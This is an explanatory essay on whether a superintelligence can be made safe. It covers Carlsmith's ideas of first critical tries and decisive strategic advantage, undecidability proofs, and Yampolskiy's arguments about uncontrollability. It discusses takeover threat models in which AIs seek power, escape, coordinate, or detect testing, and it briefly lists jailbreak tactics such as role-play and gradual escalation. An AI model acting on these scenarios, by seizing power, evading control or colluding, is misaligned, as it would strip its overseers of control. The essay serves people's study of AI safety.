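# Can a superintelligence be made safe, and must the first attempt succeed?

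## What it means to make a superintelligence safe, and to have one attempt

A superintelligence is an AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and scientific research. As of late November 2026, nobody has built one. For about twenty-five years, researchers have disagreed about whether anyone could make such a system safe. Some hold that nobody can. Others think it is possible, but that the first system able to overpower humanity must be safe, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. If humanity's survival depends on one attempt, it also matters who makes it, whether a small team, a state project like the Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the first atomic bombs), or a broad collaboration.

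### The terms

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a superintelligence as a system vastly better than any expert at practically every mental task where that is possible. Tic-tac-toe is an exception because nobody can improve on perfect play. A superintelligence need not be as capable as physics allows, but it would plan a military campaign better than any general and also find a proof that had escaped every mathematician.

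"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this debate. Carlsmith defines safety as avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs seek power against the intentions of their users and designers and come to dominate the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. This definition excludes a dictator using an obedient superintelligence to oppress a country, because the dictator has not lost control of it. It also excludes people voluntarily handing power to AIs, although an AI that already runs the army or a laboratory's computer security can do far more damage if it later turns on people.

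Alignment means giving an AI goals and motives that keep it from acting against people even when it could. An aligned AI that runs a bank's payments does not steal the money, even when no auditor could ever find out. Control means using outside limits and correction to keep an AI from doing harm, whatever its motives. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, relied on control when it disconnected its most capable models from the internet before resuming their training (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

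An AI or group of AIs has a decisive strategic advantage when it would succeed if it tried to disempower all humans. An AI that secretly controlled every major power's weapons would have this advantage even if it never used them. By definition, outside limits can no longer stop an AI in that position, so safety depends on what it chooses to do, and therefore entirely on its alignment.

The first critical try is the first time an AI, or a group of AIs, holds a decisive strategic advantage, so that nobody can undo a bad enough failure. For example, it would begin when an AI that could defeat every army on Earth went into service. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is happening.

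The single attempt need not come with the first superintelligence. A superintelligence in a well-defended world might be unable to take over, while a less capable system might manage it if governments had handed it their armies. Developers can also practice beforehand, for example by catching a weaker AI trying to escape and learning from that. Carlsmith thinks people are worried largely by a further claim, that lessons from lower-stakes settings will not be good enough. A single attempt is frightening only where failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith notes that the first sip from any bottle of water is in a loose sense a critical try, since the water might contain poison, but nobody minds because poison is so unlikely.

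The attempt may also involve many AIs rather than one dominant machine. Carlsmith calls the advantage unilateral if a single AI agent could take over without help from other AIs. A group of agents has a coordination advantage if it would succeed by working together and is able to do so. Agents have a correlation advantage if, without any agreement between them, enough of them seek power within some window of time that humans end up powerless. The length of the window matters because people have time to deal with one escaped agent if the next escapes six months later, but may not if it escapes within a few days.

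Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever reaches a unilateral advantage, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to each AI. But defence against a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender, and the agents that limit one another's power might then be able to take over as a group. Restricting communication between them would help, as would using defensive tools that are not agents. Even so, a war or some other breakdown could give many agents the same opportunity at once, without any need for them to communicate. So a world with many AI developers and no clear leader can still face a first critical try.

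### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of whether superintelligence can be safe often slide between four statements:

1. Impossibility: no superintelligence can be safe.
2. No guarantee: safety is possible, but nobody can guarantee it.
3. One try: safety is possible, but the first critical try must succeed.
4. Finality: one success would settle the matter for good.

The claim that a superintelligence cannot be made safe contradicts the claim that the first critical attempt must succeed, because the second assumes that success is possible. If safety is impossible, taking great care over the first attempt is useless, and the only sensible advice is never to build a superintelligence. The contradiction is easy to miss because people on both sides may call for a halt today, some because they think safety is unreachable and others because they think nobody is ready. Only the second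 group could accept better alignment research as a reason to end the halt.

The lack of a guarantee that a superintelligence will be safe is compatible with safety being possible and with it being impossible. If every superintelligence is unsafe, nobody can guarantee that one is safe. If some are safe, their makers may still have no way to establish this beforehand. Carlsmith allows for this second case when he says that the default path could be "objectively safe, even if subjectively risky". A proof that nobody can guarantee safety would therefore not show that safety is impossible, or that a careful first attempt is bound to fail. The usual wording, "possible but not guaranteed", does contradict impossibility, but only because it also asserts that safety is possible.

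Even if the first attempt to make a superintelligence safe must succeed, it may not be the last. Carlsmith thinks there might be a second, since someone could go on to build an even more powerful AI that also holds a decisive strategic advantage. His definition of solving the alignment problem is deliberately modest. A developer has solved it once they have built superintelligent agents and can safely use their main abilities, with no loss of control up to that point. The developer doesn't have to be able to continue safely to the most powerful AI anyone could ever build ("safety at all scales"), and the world doesn't have to be secure forever ("permanent safety"), or even for the next few decades. A developer could solve the problem in this sense while a rogue AI from somewhere else was already loose, or while less careful competitors held most of the power.

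On Carlsmith's account, a safe superintelligence could help make its successors safe and help governments coordinate, or it could report that it sees no safe way to go further. For the first success to settle the problem for good, something more is needed, such as a pivotal act, which is a single action by the holder of a safe AI that prevents anyone else from building an unsafe one. Who should make the attempt therefore depends partly on whether one success is enough. A brilliant team that exists for ten years might do if it is, but the case for lasting institutions is better if success has to be repeated with each stronger system and by every developer who reaches that level.

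### From friendly AI to aligned AI

The goal was earlier called friendly AI, a term that goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published by the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He used it to mean the production of actions that benefit and do not harm humans, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, however far beyond human level. Because of that scope, he rejected every solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain such an AI by force. In today's terms, he relied entirely on alignment and not on control. He pictured programmers designing the AI's goal system part by part, including mechanisms to detect its own mistakes. As an ideal, he described an AI that would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had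 been wrong about what that was. Even in this early version, a good enough design would correct its makers' errors, so they did not have to get every detail right in advance. Yudkowsky (2008) brought the subject to a wider readership with a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he also sorted strategies by how many people would have to cooperate.

Developers of today's leading systems train a large neural network to predict text, then adjust it by rewarding the answers and actions they want, instead of writing a goal system. Any motives the system has come from that training, and nobody can yet read them reliably from the billions of numbers inside the network. "Aligned AI" replaced "friendly AI" as the usual name, and much of the work moved from design to finding out what training has produced. The dispute also spread to governments and company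 heads. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, because if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, racing towards it raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. Yudkowsky returned to the first critical try in a May 2026 essay. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

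### AI capabilities in November 2026

The newest systems are already superhuman at some tasks and do a growing share of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, places the model GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", the top level of the company's risk scale, for cybersecurity. OpenAI also calls it the first model it has released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, in passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but this remains a claim until other mathematicians have examined it. The best evidence on AI research itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).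 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. People still run the process, and METR understands that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

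These findings deserve some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. The speed-up may also hold only for well-specified tasks, the kind that a program can grade. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, does not explain the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

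Doubling the overall rate of AI progress takes a much larger speed-up in research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double; Cotra works with a factor of two to three. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two inputs matter about equally, so that progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With experiment compute held fixed, two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones,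 which brings her estimate of today's speed-up in labour to roughly tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold. The two figures are close, but this is weak confirmation because the equal weights are an assumption and the employees were rating themselves.

The end point of this trend is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet", the company wrote in June. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but it assumes that the acceleration compounds, which may not happen.

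The speed of AI progress matters because the usual plan for the first critical try is to learn from weaker systems beforehand, which requires time between the last AI that could not take over and the first one that could. If each model helps to build the next, that interval shrinks, and 80,000 Hours notes that every round leaves less time to check a model before it starts work on its successor. Carlsmith also considers rapid self-improvement one of the main ways a single agent could outgrow everything that might restrain it.

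## Mathematical proofs that safety cannot be guaranteed

If developers could prove, before switching on a superintelligence, that it would never do harm, they would not need years of practice on weaker systems. Engineers already have proofs of this kind for some software, including an operating system and programs that schedule trains. Several authors claim to have shown mathematically that no such proof is possible for a superintelligence. Most of their arguments are based on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

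### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Every computer program, given some input, either stops eventually or runs forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero and then quits will stop. A program that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to quit, will run forever. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who could tell in advance whether it stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is true.

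The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly reports, after a finite time, whether the program stops on that input. Turing showed that no such procedure exists. If somebody had written one, called H, they could also write a program, D, that takes the text of a program as its input and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H returns, so H is wrong about D.

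The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer it correctly for every case. Many individual cases are still easy, like the countdown. A cautious procedure could also avoid ever being wrong by returning "stops" only when it has found a proof and "don't know" otherwise, but it would often return "don't know".

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything a program does. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as ever printing the letter X, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof for this example takes any program T and builds a new program that runs T silently and then prints an X. The new program prints an X exactly when T stops, so a procedure that could detect X-printing in every program would solve the halting problem. The theorem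 concerns only behaviour, so a procedure can still check whether a program's text is shorter than a hundred lines.

### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the same construction with harm in place of the letter X. Their proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure Harm(R, D) that decides, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm humans.
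2. Take any program T and input I. T runs sealed off from the outside world, so running it hurts nobody.
3. Write a program HaltHarm(T, I) that first runs T on I and then, if T has stopped, runs a routine that harms humans.
4. HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T stops.
5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops, for every T and I. Since no procedure can do that, Harm cannot exist.

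To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful action available. The first assumption matters because the halting problem applies to a machine that can run any program, even if the machine never changes. Whether it does harm then depends on which program it runs.

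The proof is correct. It shows that no gatekeeper can sort every program correctly into harmful and harmless, but a gatekeeper might still keep out all the harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping every program that would do harm and letting all others through. If the gatekeeper may also reject harmless programs, the impossibility disappears. A gatekeeper that rejects everything is safe, and so is one that admits only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. Such restrictions would make a superintelligence less useful, but computability theory does not establish by how much.

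Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. This limit applies to a checker that must judge every possible program, but the chance of error can be zero for a particular program.

### Programs that anyone can prove safe

The last few lines of an insulin pump's software can provably limit the dose, however complicated the AI model that proposes it. The model proposes a dose x. If no number has arrived after one second, the program sets x to 0. If x is below 0, the pump delivers 0 units; if x is above 5, it delivers 5; otherwise it delivers x. These three cases cover every possible x, and the dose is at most 5 in each, so the program never orders more than 5 units at once. This proof covers infinitely many values of x and doesn't require knowing how the model chose x. It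 does assume that the model cannot rewrite these lines.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge based its reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), on this difference between arbitrary and particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, CSER argued, engineers routinely predict some consequences of running a specific program, and they can write code that is easier to verify.

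Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They accept that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) works for restricted programs and inputs, but think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER answered that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle.

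Part of this reply is now outdated. AI agents routinely write and run their own programs, and a superintelligence that could not would be much less useful. However, an agent can run any program under a time limit, which avoids the halting problem because one can wait until the limit and see whether the program has stopped. It remains hard to predict what the program will do before then. CSER concedes this and calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

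### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica made a more constructive proposal in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that nobody can test an arbitrary AI for alignment, and recommend building AIs from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. A longer version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*.

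They start from an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations and then stops. If its input is L bits long, a developer could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every output. This makes alignment decidable, but the check is hardly practical. A text of forty characters, at eight bits each, has about 10^96 possible versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So they suggest a filter, similar to the cut-off in the insulin pump. A "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy answer.

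The problem returns when developers run the network in a loop, as they do to make an agent that acts, looks at the result and acts again. The loop may never end, so the judge may never get a final output to examine. Melo and colleagues want every agent to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. A counter outside the agent can enforce this limit. They also propose building it into the agent's goals, by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs anything the agent could gain. The counter looks more dependable, because the penalty makes stopping attractive only if the agent pursues the goal its designers wrote down, and that is still in question.

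Their guarantee is only as reliable as the program that classifies outputs as harmful or harmless. They assume that somebody has already written this program, and they call this the main difficulty in practice. For an insulin dose, the program only has to compare the dose with the number 5. For a thousand lines of code or a new molecule design, it would have to predict what people will do with them. It would also have to detect harm that builds up over many outputs, even when each is unobjectionable alone. They acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment checkable but does not produce it.

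### Finite machines and self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the finite memory of real computers does not provide a way around Turing's theorem, although it seems to put them outside it. The paper is a single-author preprint, posted in June 2026 before any peer review. It takes the word "unverifiability" from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues more broadly that advanced AI is uncontrollable.

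Gumbau Mezquita grants that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, because a checker can search all its states, but the search can take too long to be feasible. He shows that in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. All known methods for such problems can take exponentially long. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, about 10^44 by his figure, but no computer could go through them all.

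For all finite systems taken together, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite world, however large. If a program stops, a finite table can record its whole run, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. A logical formula can describe a correct table for a given program, including the stop at the end, so some finite table fits the formula exactly when the program stops. A procedure that could decide whether a statement holds in every finite world would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

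But the hardware a system could ever occupy has some upper limit, so a developer does not need a certificate for finite machines of every size. The question is decidable again below any fixed limit, so the result about difficulty is the one that matters for real machines. It too concerns the worst case, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that it does not make every safety property intractable.

He wants the universal certificate because an AI may rewrite itself. He models this as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. He then concludes that, given a safe current version, no procedure can decide whether the next one will be safe.

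That conclusion does not follow as stated, as his own example shows. In the example, a program counts as "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and the rule turns every program into one that answers on at most one input. Every safe program thus has an unsafe successor, so anyone told that the current version is safe can predict that the next will be unsafe. The question is undecidable under some other rules, for instance if the new version answers only when the old one would output a zero on some input. So self-modification can make safety impossible to predict, but it does not always do so. Gumbau Mezquita describes two ways to avoid this problem. Designers can allow only a small, fixed set of changes, which he says sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement, or they can make the system halt after each change until a checker has approved the new version, which he says sacrifices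 time.

Gumbau Mezquita also has a theorem about testing, which concerns a system that behaves well on test inputs 0 to t and badly on every later input. When the testers add input t + 1, the system changes so that it passes that test too and fails from t + 2 onwards. It therefore passes every test but is never safe. The argument is valid for verifiers that only check outputs. He extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that it can inspect only a finite part of the system's behaviour. The insulin pump is a counterexample, because reading a few lines of its code shows what it will do for infinitely many inputs. He is closer to the truth about today's neural networks, which are still too opaque for a proof like that, so developers depend heavily on tests.

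### Are safe systems vanishingly rare?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the most sweeping claims. It is also a single-author preprint, and Yao posted it in June 2025 while a machine check of its main theorems was still in progress. It claims, among other things, that safe neural networks form a set of measure zero. This means that a network chosen at random has no chance of being safe, just as an infinitely sharp dart has no chance of hitting a given line on a board.

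Yao's proof fails. Yao gives each network a safety margin, calls the network safe if its margin is at least some threshold, and states that the margin changes continuously with the network's parameters. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a network has a margin of 3. A small enough change to its parameters leaves the margin near 3, so every network in some region around it is also safe, and that region has positive measure. Yao gets the opposite result by claiming that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below the threshold, which is true only of networks whose margin is exactly at the threshold.

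Yao's own simulation does not support the claim that safe policies have measure zero either. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of hazard below 1%, which is a looser standard than perfect safety. Rarity among random networks is also weak evidence that training cannot find a safe policy. Hardly any random setting of a network's numbers gives a model that can write a sentence, yet developers routinely find such settings by training. Yao also proves that training will almost never reach the safe set, but the proof takes as an axiom that the set is extremely thin, which is the point in dispute.

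Yao's other main result is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if a "no" answer has a short proof, in this case a single input on which the system does harm. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. Yao starts with the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables is true for all 2^m combinations of values. Yao then constructs a policy that reads a combination and acts safely if the formula is true for it and unsafely if it is false. This policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast safety checker would also quickly solve a coNP-complete problem.

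This construction is sound, but it covers only tiny error rates. One bad combination among 2^m gives an error rate of 1/2^m, and the proof applies only if the tolerated error is smaller than that. Yao says society will accept an error rate of at most one in a billion from powerful systems. At that tolerance, the proof works only up to m = 29, or about 540 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can try them all. The proof no longer applies for larger m, so it doesn't cover the more complex systems, where Yao claims that meeting the tolerance is intractable.

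Yao defends the focus on worst cases by pointing out that a capable AI with bad goals will seek out the rare situations in which safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input, but the hardness result is about the worst system, the one hardest to check. Developers may choose to build a system that is easier to check. Current training methods give them little choice, but new methods could give them more.

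### Guardrails and unprovable truths

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examines the more everyday danger of people tricking a chatbot into giving out forbidden information. He calls a system aligned if it answers acceptable requests and blocks the others. He claims that every finite set of guardrails lets some harmful request through. He derives this from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

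The unprovable statement in his proof has the form "every program that outputs the text x is longer than n bits". Suppose a checker could prove this for some harmful request x, with n equal to a million. A short program could then search through all requests and proofs until it found a request with such a proof, and output that request. Writing the number one million takes only about 20 bits, so this program would be far shorter than a million bits. But it would output a text that had been proved to require a program longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists when n is large enough.

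The unprovable fact here concerns the length of programs, not whether a request is harmful. A filter that answers only a hundred approved questions lets no harmful request through, whatever its makers can prove about program lengths. The attacks Vassilev lists support his practical warning better than the proof does. They include hiding a request in a poem or a role-play and escalating gradually over a conversation. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and adding rules, which is sensible with or without the theorem.

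*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses the same measure, the length of the shortest program that produces a text, to argue that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy. This claim is closer to safety, but here too a cautious verifier could refuse whatever it cannot certify. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from the work of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But unpredictable behaviour can stay within known limits. For example, a few lines of code can ensure that a strong chess program makes only legal moves, even though nobody can foresee all of them.

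### A guarantee and a low probability of failure

People accept many technologies without proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a phone application will not set off a chain of events ending in a nuclear launch, yet people use phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence extends to a superintelligence, which learns and adapts, but acknowledge that their theorem cannot settle the question.

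Testing can show that failure is rare. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its makers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes three billion tests, or about 35 days at a thousand per second. The calculation holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the system. They are not a fair sample if attackers will choose some of the inputs, or if the AI can tell when it is being tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes that a score of 99.9% matters less than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a claim of safety has to rule those out. Rare errors also become frequent when an AI makes many decisions. Yao calculates that an AI making a thousand decisions per second, with one catastrophic error in a billion, would cause a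 catastrophe every 11.6 days.

A proof would avoid the sampling problem because it covers every input that meets its assumptions. This appeals to Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whom Melo and colleagues cite as arguing that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. In the plan Melo and colleagues describe, developers would build AI from components with proven safety properties and run it on hardware that enforces "provable contracts".

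The main objection is that someone has to specify what the proof must establish. The insulin pump proof concerns a number. The theorem can hold even if five units is too much for a small child, the motor jams, or a nurse has set the pump up for the wrong patient. The gap between what is proved and safety is much wider for a general system. Yao believes, but doesn't prove, that no complete specification of "don't manipulate humans" can exist, and no author discussed here supplies one. Proofs look more promising for narrower properties, for instance that a program cannot open a network connection.

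A proof's assumptions need checking too. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents machine-checked guarantees for systems built around language models, including one about sensitivity to small edits of the text. The theorem behind that guarantee always holds, but the guarantee applies only when a certain condition is met. The condition was met in 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, so the certificate was mostly unavailable for the kind of input an attacker would use.

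In the physical world, a certificate also depends on how well its makers know the system and its surroundings. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves a limit on certificates for machines whose designers have an imperfect model and limited data. Suppose engineers have tested a drone only in light wind and want to certify a flight through a storm. They want a certificate that is never wrong, narrows down where the drone can end up, and assumes nothing about how far their model errs in strong wind, but they can have at most two of these properties. A useful and reliable certificate therefore needs an assumption about conditions that nobody has measured. A superintelligence asked to do something nobody has done before would often be working in such conditions.

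## Arguments that a more intelligent system can or cannot be kept safe

The theorems do not rule out building a superintelligence that is in fact safe, so anyone who calls this impossible needs other arguments. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, has collected more of them than anyone else. He objects that researchers work on the control problem without having shown that it has a solution, and he concludes that it has none. By "control" he means both limiting an AI from outside and shaping its motives, so his conclusion covers alignment too.

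### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
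- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to the gym because it thinks a workout would do them good.

He argues against explicit control with a paradox. If somebody orders the AI to disobey, it breaks the order whether it obeys or disobeys, so no AI can obey every possible order. This is true but harmless, since a car that answers a contradictory order with an error message hurts nobody. The car that stops on the highway is a better objection to literal obedience, and so is a passenger who orders the car to run somebody over.

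Yampolskiy's example of delegated control is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy objects that this AI would serve an imaginary future humanity, whose values people alive today might detest. He also cites a scenario by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in which a benevolent superintelligence reasons that nobody suffers from not existing, and decides that it would be kindest if no conscious beings existed.

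Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes. Yampolskiy thinks they trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither: "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

Part of the case against delegated control rests on his claim that an adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful. But a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants is useful because she knows more about medicine. A superintelligence could likewise share people's goals and be far better at working out how to reach them. Metzinger's scenario is still a reasonable warning against an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions without asking anyone.

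### From "no safe kind of control" to "no safe design"

Yampolskiy's conclusion goes well beyond the four cases. He writes that people will fail to find a safe design because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist", not because of bad luck or lack of effort. His reason is that no definition of control is both safe and desirable. His conclusion doesn't follow, for two reasons.

His proof is only meant to show that nobody can have both safety and control with 100% certainty. He treats anything less than certainty as unsafe, saying that partial safety does not exist where humanity's survival is at stake. But people would have good reason to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to a one-in-ten chance. He also grants that a system with the right balance of capability and control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

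The other problem is how he defines "safe" and "controlled". He counts an AI that obeys every order as unsafe, because people may order something terrible, and an AI that refuses some orders as uncontrolled. Since every AI either obeys all orders or refuses some, every design fails by definition. On Carlsmith's narrower definition, safety means that AIs do not seize power against their makers' intentions, so an AI could refuse to design a plague, let people switch it off, and still be safe.

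Yampolskiy's own comparison with babies illustrates the difference between being well looked after and being in control. Babies are not in control, but they get their far more intelligent parents to look after them and are much better off than babies without parents. He fears that humanity will have to choose between being cared for like a baby and being free. That may be a good reason not to want even a kind superintelligence, but it is not evidence that one cannot exist.

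### Can the less intelligent party stay in charge?

Yampolskiy also sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can indefinitely control a more intelligent one. He argues that if the controller must be at least as intelligent as the AI it controls, people need a second superintelligence to control the first, a third to control the second, and so on forever. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that permanently controlling another rational agent requires anticipating and preventing every countermeasure that agent might take.

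This is a strong argument against relying on outside limits, and most people who think superintelligence can be safe accept it. It is much weaker against alignment, because an AI that does not want to escape would not look for countermeasures. People would still have to give the AI the right motives before it became more capable than they were, and find out whether they had succeeded.

Yampolskiy doubts that people could find out whether a superintelligence is safe, because he thinks nobody can predict one. He reasons that a person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. Unpredictable behaviour can still stay within known limits. For example, a chess program may make moves that nobody predicted, but all of them are legal.

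Yampolskiy also finds support in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. According to W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence, because they cannot model everything it might do. However, the variety a regulator needs depends on what it has to keep stable. A thermostat turns up the heating when a room is cold, whether the cause is the weather or an open window, and it works without identifying the cause. People might likewise manage with a simple check on the outcomes they care about, but nobody has such a check for whether an AI is planning to take over.

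In a later podcast, Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument as a list of premises. He argues that AI systems keep changing and existential mistakes allow no second chance, so safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has achieved with any complex program.

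The comparison with perpetual motion works if the risk stays constant. With a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it approaches zero over longer periods. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total can never exceed 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ... = 2%. Humanity then has at least a 98% chance of surviving forever, even though the software is never perfect. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but no comparable law rules out a falling risk, so whether the risk would fall like this is an empirical question. It might if each safe system helped to find the faults in the next, but perhaps not if self-modification kept introducing new ones.

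### Drift towards conditions that kill people

Remmelt Ellen, Forrest Landry and a few others have an argument that would apply even to an AI with good goals. They call the process substrate-needs convergence. It concerns machinery that has become self-sufficient, so that it runs, repairs and reproduces all its own parts without human help, from the mines to the chip factories. The argument goes roughly like this:

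1. The parts and their software vary, and they affect their surroundings in countless ways that nobody intended.
2. Some of these effects happen to help the parts that cause them to last, spread or get copied. Those parts become more common, whatever goals the system has.
3. Machines need different conditions from people. Chips work without oxygen and tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies.
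4. Over time, the machinery therefore changes the planet to suit itself, and the result is outside the narrow range in which people can live.
5. No control system can prevent this. Tracking all the side effects of one component takes many other components, and these have side effects of their own.

Landry has estimated that the process would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the whole ecosystem.

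One reply is that an aligned superintelligence would notice the danger and prevent it, if necessary by shutting itself down. Ellen answers that it could not notice everything, and that small unnoticed effects can grow large. He is right that no system can track every effect of its own hardware. But a drift that makes the planet uninhabitable has to change something large, such as the temperature or the oxygen in the air, and instruments can detect such changes early. For example, governments began phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without knowing where each molecule had gone.

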